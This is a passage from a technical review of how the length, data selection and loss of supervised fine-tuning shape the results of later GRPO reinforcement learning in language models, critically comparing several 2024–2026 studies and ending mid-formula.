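Liu and colleagues explain this as a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training could no longer easily change the model. Long SFT had moved a small subset of parameters very far from their original values, and reinforcement learning moved them much less than SFT had. The over-trained model had larger gradients throughout GRPO, yet its parameters changed less, possibly because the gradients kept changing direction. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so larger gradients don't by themselves produce larger steps, and steps in opposing directions mostly cancel out.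 The larger gradients are some evidence against the theory that over-trained models fail because their rollouts provide no gradient.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer requests using software tools. Long SFT hurt performance on the retail tasks used for reinforcement learning. After that training, the over-trained model succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one. There is no sign that long SFT hurt transfer to airline tasks, which were not part of the training. The over-trained model succeeded on 19.9% of those, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained one.

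### Averaging the weights

An over-trained model can still be useful if developers undo part of the training. Liu and colleagues first average every parameter of the over-trained model with its value in the base model, which halves the changes that SFT made. They then find the positions where the two models' entropies differ most, which are mostly logical connecting words, and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the logit of the next token. They reset the neurons that contribute most, about 1% for each position, to their values in the base model.

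The repaired model scored only 8.1% in mathematics before reinforcement learning, the lowest of any starting point in the comparison, but 19.7% afterwards, almost as much as the model fine-tuned for only two epochs. Averaging alone reached 19.3%, so it accounts for most of the recovery. Giving the over-trained model a weight of 55% instead of 50% in the average raised that score to 20.1%.

The team also reports that the repair improves generalisation, because the repaired model had the highest average score across three question-answering tests outside mathematics. But these tests are multiple-choice, and EvoLM-4B scored around or below chance on them. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, the repaired model reached 26.2% after reinforcement learning. Such scores probably depend more on whether the model gives its answer in the expected form than on what it knows. The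 mathematics results are more informative, and there the repair slightly lowered the moderately trained model's score, from 20.0% to 18.9%.

Dang and colleagues average the latest SFT checkpoint with the one saved after the first epoch, rather than with the base model. In their experiments on small models, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the first, and both measures kept rising as SFT went on. Sampling at a higher temperature also increased pass@k, but it lowered accuracy and never matched the pass@k of the final averaged model. GRPO then reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either the last checkpoint or the one with the best pass@4.

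This suggests that shrinking the changes to the weights preserves part of what SFT teaches while removing much of the overconfidence. It is less clear whether averaging is better than stopping early, since it was better in Dang and colleagues' runs but about equal in Liu and colleagues' mathematics results. Its practical advantage is that developers don't have to know in advance when to stop.

### Two coding models with different outcomes

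Aphale and Liu tested moderate amounts of SFT, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to 5,000 programming problems. They then trained each selected checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They used three random seeds and kept everything except the length of SFT the same. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on 40 programming problems with 20 samples per problem. The peak in the table is the highest pass@10 in these tests after averaging over the seeds.

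| Qwen SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.932 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.901 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.907 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.902 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.897 | 0.481 |

In all three seeds, the checkpoint with the best accuracy before reinforcement learning did worst during it. Pass@64 barely changed with longer supervised fine-tuning, so the models could still solve nearly the same share of problems within 64 attempts.

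DeepSeek showed no such reversal. Its pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.351 to 0.413 over the same range of epochs, and its peak pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891. The team continued SFT to 9.6 epochs but did not run GRPO on the later checkpoints. DeepSeek's entropy never fell as low as that of the most heavily trained Qwen checkpoint.

Aphale and Liu explain the difference with the reward-variance formula from the section on pass@k. They say long SFT makes the rollouts in a group nearly identical, so few groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. The policy then deteriorates, which leaves even fewer mixed groups. With one seed, the most heavily trained Qwen model fell to a pass@1 of 0.020 by step 200, well below the threshold of 0.083 for groups of eight. At that pass@1, about 85% of groups would provide no training signal. DeepSeek stayed far above the threshold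 throughout.

A proposed warning system uses two checks. Developers would treat a checkpoint as risky if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. They would then stop a run if entropy falls by more than half between training steps 10 and 150.

### Whether low entropy caused the failure

The first of several problems with this account is that the entropy values cover only the first token after the prompt. They are little guide to the rest of the response, which averages about 400 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the entropy gaps between the moderately trained and the over-trained model were largest at numerical answers, formula formatting and connecting words, most of which come after the first token.

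Entropy also fell as the number of epochs rose, so almost anything else that changes steadily during SFT would predict the outcome about as well. Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, the rank correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1. The best test is a case where entropy and training time predict different outcomes. With one seed, the checkpoint at 3.8 epochs had higher entropy (0.192 nats) than those at 1.9 epochs (0.163) and 2.9 epochs (0.137), but its pass@10 peaked at only 0.585, compared with 0.765 and 0.636. Training time predicted the order of these results, and entropy did not. Aphale and Liu treat this as noise in the entropy measurement, which may be right, but that leaves no evidence to show whether entropy or training time explains the outcome.

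The collapse also does not look like a policy settling on one response per problem. Such a policy would have a success rate near 0 or 1 on each problem, so its pass@10 would be about the same as its pass@1. At step 200, the failing Qwen model had a pass@1 of 0.020 and a pass@10 of 0.176, close to the 0.183 it would have reached with the same success rate on every problem. About 16 of the 800 sampled programs were correct, and the pass@10 implies that these were spread over roughly a dozen problems. The model had become bad at nearly every problem, and many of its wrong answers may have resembled each other, but the success rates do not show whether they did.

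A lack of signal also doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the first place, because a group without a signal leaves the policy unchanged. In the same run, pass@1 dropped from 0.187 before GRPO to 0.085 at step 50, still above the threshold. At that accuracy, up to 51% of groups could still have been mixed, so something in the updates was making the model worse while they still carried information. Aphale and Liu point to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, but these more plausibly explain a slow decline later on. The run also recovered somewhat after step 200, when pass@10 rose from 0.176 to 0.331, so the policy was still changing.

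Expected reward variance, the theory's measure of the signal, ranks the Qwen checkpoints in the wrong order. When calculated from mean accuracy, it was highest for the checkpoint that did worst, and its correlation with peak pass@10 was −0.75. This is partly because mean accuracy doesn't show how success rates differ between prompts. The accuracies also come from the test problems, whereas the signal depends on the training problems. Aphale and Liu had selected training problems that a Qwen checkpoint from the middle of SFT solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts.

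A larger evaluation changes the picture further. It used the same 40 problems with 128 samples each, before and after reinforcement learning.

| SFT epochs | Qwen before | Qwen after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| 1.9 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.594 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| 5.8 | 0.700 | 0.553 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

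All five Qwen checkpoints lost pass@10 during reinforcement learning, though those with little SFT still gained in pass@1. With one epoch of SFT, for example, pass@1 was 0.151 before GRPO and between 0.276 and 0.335 during it. Because this training procedure lowered pass@10 from every starting point, it is a poor test of how much SFT best prepares a model for successful reinforcement learning.

The gap between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs also shrinks, from 0.325 in the tests during training to 0.044 in the final evaluation. The number of samples cannot explain this, because the pass@10 estimator is unbiased. The most heavily trained model's final score of 0.553 is higher than its supposed peak of 0.481. Some other difference between the two evaluations must explain the change, and until someone identifies it, the smaller gap is the safer estimate.

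With only 40 test problems, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. Using three seeds does not remove the uncertainty from such a small test set, because every run used the same problems. Even so, the two longest rounds of SFT, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs, led to the lowest pass@10 in both evaluations. The order of the other three checkpoints differs between the two.

In the larger evaluation, the best Qwen checkpoint had 1.9 epochs of SFT. Its entropy of 0.163 nats was below the proposed limit, so the first step of the warning system would have marked it as risky. With the seed that Aphale and Liu used to calibrate the system, the checkpoint at 3.8 epochs would have passed. The limit also does not carry over between models, since DeepSeek improved from a starting entropy of 0.185 nats, while Qwen's pass@10 fell from a starting entropy of 0.227 nats.

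DeepSeek's results are consistent with the threshold theory, but its model was also larger and much more accurate from the start. Running the failing Qwen checkpoint with groups of 32 would test the theory more directly, because it would lower the threshold to 0.021.

### Attempts to rescue the overtrained coding model

Aphale and Liu tried two changes to the Qwen runs, each with a single seed. One was a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which lowered peak pass@10 from 0.824 to 0.684 after one epoch of SFT and from 0.527 to 0.461 after 5.8 epochs. They tried only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have lowered pass@10 less.

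Ordinary SFT gives the demonstrated token a target probability of 1. Label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 lowers that target to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary, which keeps the model from becoming completely certain. Applying it to the 5.8-epoch checkpoint raised the checkpoint's entropy above that of any other in the study. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.187 to 0.600, the best of any Qwen checkpoint, but peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 0.214, the worst of all.

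Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient for successful GRPO. Their explanation is that smoothing gives extra probability to arbitrary tokens rather than to other sensible continuations.

But the numbers do not fit this explanation well. A model that matched the smoothed targets would pick an arbitrary token at about one position in ten, or about 40 times in a 400-token response, and could hardly write a correct program 60% of the time. Either the model stayed far from its targets or the accuracy figure comes from different sampling settings. The result is also a problem for the threshold theory, because with a mean success rate of 0.600, as many as 98% of groups could have contained both right and wrong answers. Until the experiment is repeated, it mainly shows that a model can have high entropy and high accuracy before reinforcement learning and still have a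 very poor run.

### Other evidence on when to stop

Too little SFT can be as harmful as too much. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on demonstrations from GPT-OSS-120B to teach it to run Python code while reasoning. At first, the model copied the teacher's habit of calling the tool but didn't use it well. Tool calls rose sharply, accuracy fell and more responses hit the length limit. With further training, the calls became useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 improved. Eventually, performance levelled off or declined as the model picked up incidental features of the teacher's responses, such as their length.

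The team started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training from epoch 8 was stable, but the runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. The model at epoch 1 called the tool often but without a sound strategy, and reinforcement learning amplified its bad habits. The model at epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than the one at epoch 8, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would have selected the checkpoint whose run collapsed.

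Cheng and colleagues attribute the later failure to a numerical mismatch, not entropy. One program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. GRPO uses these probabilities to measure how far the policy has moved. The mismatch was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8. They suspect that the over-trained model produced more tokens with extremely low probabilities, especially after receiving the output of its code. In separate runs, training collapsed with four updates per batch of rollouts but stayed stable with one. The amount of SFT that is safe may therefore depend on the reinforcement learning procedure that follows.

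In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) recommend stopping fine-tuning when the model's responses are most varied. They measure variety by entropy and self-BLEU, which indicates how many word sequences the responses share. In their mathematics experiments, checkpoints chosen this way did better after reinforcement learning than those with the highest scores. They report that a model can drift too far from the base model's distribution even before it overfits in the usual sense.

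Li and colleagues also propose replacing the standard loss with the Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, which stops training on different parts of the data at different times. According to *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, a summary of their work by the outlet Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, the loss gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. It also relaxes training on later tokens when the model is already confident about the text before them. They find that this loss leads to better results after reinforcement learning than early stopping based on variety.

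Stopping fine-tuning when variety peaks makes sense if variety first rises as the model learns new ways of reasoning and then falls as it memorises. It works less well if entropy falls from the start. The lightly trained checkpoint had the highest entropy of Liu and colleagues' three, but its pass@4 was seven points below that of the moderately trained one.

Two further papers report the same reversal but explain it differently. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems about wireless signals and found that reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than from an earlier one. It attributes this to reduced entropy and a narrow focus on the format of the training data. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the reversal to the difference between the text in the demonstrations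 and the text the model later writes itself. Kang and colleagues also give many examples of high SFT scores that were not followed by similarly strong results after reinforcement learning.

These studies do not support a recommended number of epochs. Aphale and Liu's most heavily trained Qwen model had processed about 29,000 demonstrations, counting repeats, while Liu and colleagues' moderately trained model had processed 200,000 at less than a third of the learning rate. Good stopping points ranged from about two epochs in these two studies to eight in the tool-use study, which compared only three checkpoints.

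Developers therefore need to measure the model itself to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint by its pass@k and the length of its rollouts. The suggestion fits the experiments by Dang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, in which pass@4 peaked before pass@1. It would have failed for Aphale and Liu's Qwen models. Their pass@10 before reinforcement learning was highest after 5.8 epochs of fine-tuning, but that checkpoint performed worst after reinforcement learning.

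## Which demonstrations to fine-tune on

The choice of demonstrations can change the outcome of reinforcement learning even when their number stays the same. Models fine-tuned on solutions with varied reasoning steps usually solve more problems after reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on similar solutions. Better exploration may be the reason, but that is less certain. Most of the experiments use a single training run per condition, and few measure entropy or pass@k before reinforcement learning.

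### From solutions to fingerprints

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of varied solution routes most directly. They selected two equally large subsets from one pool of solutions, one with varied routes and one with similar routes. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each subset, then applied GRPO to both with the same settings.

To select by route, they use the step fingerprint described earlier, which represents each solution as a list of numbers. Its rules split the text at blank lines, sentence boundaries and words that signal a new step, then label each piece as setup, computation, verification, backtracking and so on. The fingerprint includes how often each kind of step occurs and which kind follows it. If a solution sets up an equation, computes a result, checks it, backtracks, computes again and concludes, computation makes up two of its six steps and is followed once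 by a check and once by the conclusion. The rules also arrange the steps in a tree, where most steps extend the current branch, an exploratory step opens a new one, and a backtracking step attaches to an earlier point. The fingerprint also includes other features, such as the shape of this tree and the length of the steps. Zhang and colleagues rescale the features so that none dominates because of its units. For large collections, they compress 1,738 features into 96 numbers.

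For the diverse subset, they cluster the fingerprints and give each cluster a quota proportional to its size. Within a cluster, they start with the solution nearest the centre, then keep adding the one farthest from everything already chosen. The similar subset is the solutions nearest the centre of the whole pool, or of each subject area. If fingerprints were single numbers and a cluster held solutions at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, picking three by the first rule would give 3, 10 and 0, while the second would give 3, 2 and 1.

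In one pair of subsets with 50,000 solutions each, two solutions to the same problem were on average 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse subset as in the other. But both subsets had about the same number of reasoning patterns per problem (32 and 31), distributed about equally evenly. The diverse subset therefore seems to combine similar patterns in more varied ways rather than contain more kinds of reasoning.

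The procedure also does not hold the problems fixed. In the similar subset, 10,482 problems had more than one selected solution, compared with 5,910 in the diverse subset, so the subsets may differ in which problems they cover and how hard those problems are. They may also differ in solution length, which Kang and colleagues vary directly by choosing short, long or random demonstrations.

### Diverse and similar subsets after reinforcement learning

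The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks in which each kind of task, called an environment, has its own checker. OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 50,000 solutions to tasks from 64 environments, then trained on 384 environments with GRPO. On the 321 environments used in GRPO but not in SFT, pass@8 after GRPO was 16.9 points higher with the diverse subset than with the similar one.

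Over all 5,682 test questions, the model trained on diverse routes solved 1,133 that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. In total, it solved about 2,300 questions and the other model solved about 1,220. A modest difference in success rate per attempt can still produce a large gap at pass@8. If two models had success rates of 5% and 2% per attempt on every question, their pass@8 would be 34% and 15%.

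The diverse subset also gave a higher pass@64 on the OMEGA mathematics problems (45.4% compared with 39.4%) and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes (53.6% compared with 31.4%). Every Sokoban solution comes from the same game, so a wider range of tasks cannot explain that gain, although the boards might still differ in difficulty.

All these studies compare a varied subset with a deliberately narrow one, but a developer without a selection method would probably choose at random. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random choice and several other selection methods, selecting 100,000 solutions from each of three published collections. Their method had a higher mean score in every comparison, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%, which would be 0.6 to 5.4 points on a baseline score of 50%. These gains are a better guide to the practical benefit than the 16.9 points on RLVE.

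The diverse subset's advantage over the similar subset was also larger on these collections, at 4.9 to 18.5 points of average accuracy in mathematics. But the team took those measurements after only 8 or 16 of the 64 GRPO steps, so much of the lead may have come directly from SFT. Outside mathematics, the similar subset sometimes did better. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, training on the diverse subset of one collection gave a pass@4 of 1.75%, compared with 6.00% for the similar subset.

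Each of these results comes from one training run per condition. Bansal and colleagues found that the random seed could decide whether a run succeeded, so the exact size of any gap is uncertain. But the diverse subset led with several models and on very different tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall direction. The method also needs little compute. It selects examples before training, unlike approaches that reweight or filter them during training, and took about three hours on one CPU node for a pool of 2.1 million solutions.

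### One teacher or several

Using several teachers is a simpler way to vary the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues changed how many models wrote the solutions while keeping the total number of solutions fixed. After reinforcement learning on Enigmata puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 18 points higher on pass@64 with twelve teachers than with one. Increasing the number of environments in the SFT data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points.

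In a stricter comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on exactly twelve solutions per prompt. After reinforcement learning, its pass@64 was 35.2% when twelve teachers had each written one solution and 28.0% when one teacher had written all twelve. Without SFT, it was 12.8%.

When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics rather than puzzles, using twelve teachers instead of one mainly made it solve problems more reliably. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 34% to 65%, but its pass@64 rose only from 81% to 83%. After SFT with one teacher, the model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts.

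Adding teachers also changes which models the students learn from. The one-teacher condition nearly always used the same model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. If its solutions were unusually hard for the students to learn from, replacing some of them with almost any other model's would help, whether or not the solution methods became more varied. The results also did not improve steadily with the number of teachers. In one series on mathematics, average pass@1 fell from 30.4% with two teachers to 21.5% with five, and pass@64 fell from 59.0% to 55.3%. The choice of teachers therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

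Zhang and colleagues used only one teacher, which avoids this problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote every solution in a pool of about 246,000. They selected diverse and similar subsets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions from this pool, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each, and applied GRPO. Averaged over ten sets of competition problems, pass@8 was 3.39 to 6.17 points higher with the diverse subsets. Differences between the selected problems might still explain this gain.

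### The learning signal before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on varied demonstrations helps a model find correct solutions to more problems, which gives GRPO more groups containing both correct and incorrect responses. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on diverse and similar subsets of 100,000 solutions from twelve teachers. Before any reinforcement learning, they sampled eight responses from each model for each of 64 mathematics prompts.

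The diverse model gave mixed outcomes on 35 prompts (54.7%), the similar model on 30 (46.9%), and the base model on 33 (51.6%). These are the checkpoints mentioned earlier, where the one with more mixed groups had a slightly lower mean accuracy.

A difference of five prompts is weak evidence. The evidence would be strongest if every prompt that was mixed for the similar model was also mixed for the diverse one, but even then an exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. Another eight samples could also change which prompts count as mixed. Compared with the base model, the diverse model had two more mixed prompts and the similar model had three fewer. These differences are too small to establish that diverse SFT increases the signal or that similar SFT reduces it.

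The RLVE models behind the 16.9-point gain provide further support. Before reinforcement learning, the diverse model had more mixed groups and fewer groups in which every attempt failed, both with 8 samples per question and with 32. Because it had this advantage before GRPO began, some or all of its final lead may come from SFT. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a final lead does not show that the model improved more during reinforcement learning. They suggest equalising the number of mixed prompts between the two conditions to test whether the training signal from these prompts causes the advantage.

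They did not report policy entropy at any stage, but they compared the wording of correct responses after reinforcement learning, using the bigram distance described earlier. Responses from the diverse Qwen3 models were 15% to 17% farther apart over the first 128 words, but only 4% to 6% farther apart over the first 512. They did not count how many distinct routes the trained models used. Their results therefore link varied demonstrations to better coverage, but do not show that the model's own reasoning became more varied.

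### Several solutions per problem or more problems

With a fixed number of demonstrations, giving each problem several solutions means covering fewer problems. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off on OpenThoughts3, a public dataset with 16 solutions per problem. They first had a language model judge how varied the solutions were for 1,600 problems that had passed a quality filter. For 58% of them, it judged that all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy. Sampling many solutions from a teacher is therefore often not enough to get different strategies.

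Their measure, reasoning path divergence, compares two solutions step by step. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. For every step in the shorter summary, the method finds the closest step in the longer one. The divergence is the average of these smallest distances:

D(A, B) = (1/m) Σ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where the shorter solution A has m steps, the sum runs over those steps, and d is the cosine distance. If three steps have closest matches at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.2. A solution that merely adds detail to another gets a low score, because each step of the shorter one still has a close match.

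The measure is useful but imperfect. Ju and colleagues used it to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems. Another language model classified the two solutions as using different strategies in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for random pairs and 48% for pairs chosen by comparing embeddings of whole summaries.

The team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 12 epochs, each on a different set of 300 demonstrations. One set had three divergent solutions for each of 100 problems, and the other had one solution for each of 300 random problems. It then trained both models with GRPO on older AIME problems. The table gives pass@16 before and after GRPO.

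| Benchmark | One solution, before RL | Three solutions, before RL | One solution, after RL | Three solutions, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.8% | 35.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 77.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 68.1% | 69.4% | 71.1% |

The average advantage at pass@16 was 2.8 points before reinforcement learning and 2.9 points afterwards, so GRPO preserved the gain but did not amplify it. At pass@1, the advantage grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points. These are small differences on small benchmarks. For example, the five-point gain on AIME before reinforcement learning is six more solved problems out of 120, counting the same 30 problems in each of four rounds of testing. With 3,000 demonstrations and one epoch of SFT, the average gain in pass@16 was similar, at 2.6 points.

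Only part of the gain comes from showing the model different routes. Training on three random solutions to each of 100 random problems raised average pass@16 by about one point over the one-solution dataset. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, choosing divergent solutions to random problems added only 0.2 points over this random selection. Choosing problems whose solutions diverged, but picking their solutions at random, added 1.1 points, and selecting both problems and solutions for divergence added about two. The choice of problems therefore mattered more than the choice of solutions. Problems that allow several approaches may also differ from others in topic or difficulty.

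The model's own solutions barely became more varied. On problems it solved 2 to 12 times in 16 attempts, the divergence between its correct solutions was 15.8 on the team's scale, compared with 15.2 for the one-solution model. On problems it solved more often, the divergence was 12.6, compared with 13.3 for the one-solution model. Ju and colleagues interpret this as useful adaptation, in which the model explores more on hard problems and settles on one approach to easy ones, but the differences are too small to establish that.

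### Adding useful habits to demonstrations

Instead of selecting among existing solutions, developers can edit them to include habits that might help in reinforcement learning. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, derive two conditions for a model to be ready for that stage. They calculate how a small GRPO update on one problem changes expected performance on others, assuming that the rollouts come from the current policy and that the penalty for drifting from the reference model is negligible. The change is proportional to

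√(α(1 − α)) · E[A′(K₊ − K₋)],

where α is the share of correct rollouts in the group and A′ is the advantage of a response to another problem. K₊ and K₋ are the average "co-influence" of that response with the group's correct and incorrect rollouts. Two responses have a high co-influence if an update that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable. Mathematically, it is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities.

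The first condition is that the group must contain both correct and incorrect rollouts, since the square root is zero otherwise. The second is that learning from one problem must carry over to others. The formula therefore favours models for which making a correct rollout more likely on one problem also makes correct responses more likely on others.

Cen and colleagues added three habits to demonstrations for synthetic arithmetic and logic problems. The first is to do only one operation at a time, and the second is to gather the relevant facts before a calculation. The third, which they call reflection, is to try to calculate a quantity too early, notice that information is missing, and go back. They applied the first habit throughout and inserted each of the others with a probability of 10%. The edits made the demonstrations longer but didn't change their number.

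The table shows greedy accuracy on the kind of problems used in reinforcement learning. iGSM consists of generated school-level word problems, and the PromptBench task consists of chains of arithmetic.

| Task and model | Ordinary SFT, before RL | Ordinary SFT, after RL | Added habits, before RL | Added habits, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2% | 46.2% | 44.8% | 91.4% |
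| iGSM, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 57.2% | 59.2% | 89.6% |
| iGSM, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| PromptBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 2.2% | 55.2% |
| PromptBench, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.6% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 47.6% |

These are among the largest effects of SFT data on later reinforcement learning, and on PromptBench the models that started with the lowest accuracy finished with the highest. GRPO can still get a training signal at an accuracy of 2.2%. The team used 32 rollouts per problem, so about half of the groups would contain a correct answer if every problem had that success rate.

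The results also suggest that mixed outcomes alone are not enough. Cen and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from the ordinary SFT model and ran reinforcement learning only on problems with one to seven correct responses, but this did not improve the final result. One reason may be that success rates change during training, so a problem with mixed outcomes at the start may not keep them. But the team also estimated the effect of single updates directly and found that the added habits increased it considerably, which supports the second condition.

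The team also varied the solution route by giving each iGSM problem three additional solutions with the same calculations in a different valid order, which quadrupled the number of demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was the same as with ordinary SFT for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about three points higher for the other two models. On PromptBench, where they added one reordered solution per problem, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary SFT. Reordering steps therefore helps much less than teaching a useful way to work, even though both might count as variety under a fingerprint based on the sequence of steps.

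Of the three habits, only reflection is clearly exploratory. It increased the policy entropy of the fine-tuned model's responses, while the other two made the demonstrations more predictable to the model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, each habit alone improved the gain from reinforcement learning. With Llama, single habits helped only slightly, and most of the benefit required the combination. Doing one operation at a time makes each calculation easier, so part of the improvement may come from a better method rather than from exploration. Both tasks have a known structure that makes the edits easy to automate, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on ordinary mathematics.

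### Teacher solutions and the model's own responses

Demonstrations can also come from the model being trained. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses requires smaller changes to its probabilities than imitating an unfamiliar teacher, so it might preserve more alternative solutions. But these demonstrations contain only solutions the model already samples, so they are less suited to teaching the model to solve problems it can't already solve.

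Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, compares training on teacher-written solutions with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes the response and the teacher provides a probability distribution for each next token. Training moves the model's distribution towards the teacher's. The model therefore learns from its own responses, including incorrect ones, and can learn several plausible continuations from the teacher at each position.

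The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on geometry problems. Shen fine-tuned two versions on correct solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher in the same family, one with task instructions in the prompt and one without. Shen then applied GRPO to the original model and both fine-tuned versions. Entropy during GRPO was averaged within each response, then across responses.

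| Preparation | Entropy during GRPO (nats) | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, 0.07–0.11 late | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| SFT with task instructions | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| SFT without task instructions | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% |

On-policy distillation led to much higher entropy throughout and a higher pass@16 before reinforcement learning, though its pass@16 lead over the second SFT model was within the margin of error. After reinforcement learning, the differences in pass@16 were too small to distinguish from noise. The best validation accuracy during GRPO was nearly the same for all three models, between 53.1% and 53.8%. A large difference in entropy can therefore persist through training without a visible benefit, at least on a task where all the models end up performing about equally well.

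The SFT and on-policy distillation runs differ in more than who wrote the text. SFT used only the 807 problems that the teacher had solved within four attempts, whereas on-policy distillation used all 2,101, including the hardest. SFT also trains the model toward a single token, while distillation trains it toward a whole distribution. Shen recommends repeating the distillation on the same 807 problems. That would remove the difference in difficulty but not in training targets.

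Sampling the teacher more randomly is another way to raise entropy, and it allows a cleaner comparison. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested this on 4,500 health questions with four teacher responses to each. Raising the teacher's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and letting it use less likely tokens increased the student's entropy after SFT. Reinforcement learning then used rubric scores instead of a right-or-wrong check. After 200 steps, the training reward was 0.709 with the more random responses and 0.711 with the standard ones. A model prepared by on-policy distillation had higher entropy than either and reached 0.776. Since raising entropy through the teacher's sampling brought no gain, entropy alone probably does not explain the distilled model's advantage.

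Training on text that a model has generated after SFT is closer to using its own samples. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, include such data as a baseline. They fine-tune a student on teacher solutions that feature four reasoning habits, have it write new solutions, and mix these with the originals. In their own method, Tailor, a teacher studies the student's mistakes, devises ways of reasoning that would correct them, and writes demonstrations of that reasoning. They report that Tailor produces more varied data and better results after reinforcement learning. But the student in the baseline learned only four habits, while Tailor's teacher follows a wider range of instructions, so the two datasets differ in the variety of their reasoning as well as in which model wrote them.

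The effect of difficulty is even less clear, because none of these studies changes only the difficulty of the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of task types in the SFT data and measured pass@k before reinforcement learning. With three random seeds, pass@64 on unseen Enigmata puzzles rose from about 17% with two task types to about 23% with 92. Most of the gain had appeared by 22 to 42 types.

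## Fine-tuning losses designed to keep alternatives available

Developers can also keep the demonstrations as they are and change the loss. Some proposed losses preserve policy entropy, others preserve coverage, and one favours demonstrations the model could plausibly finish on its own. In the papers that introduce them, models trained with these losses are usually one to five points more accurate after reinforcement learning than models trained with cross-entropy. Higher pass@k before reinforcement learning explains this gain better than higher entropy, which explains little of it. In the main experiment on coverage, however, part of the effect may come from a gentler learning rate.

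### GEM: weakening the pull towards certainty

A cross-entropy update raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object that this penalises sensible alternatives along with bad ones. For example, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like".

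Their method, GEM, replaces the model's probabilities p in this update with a sharpened version,

q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/β),

where β lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the algorithm computes q from the current model, holds it fixed and follows the gradient of

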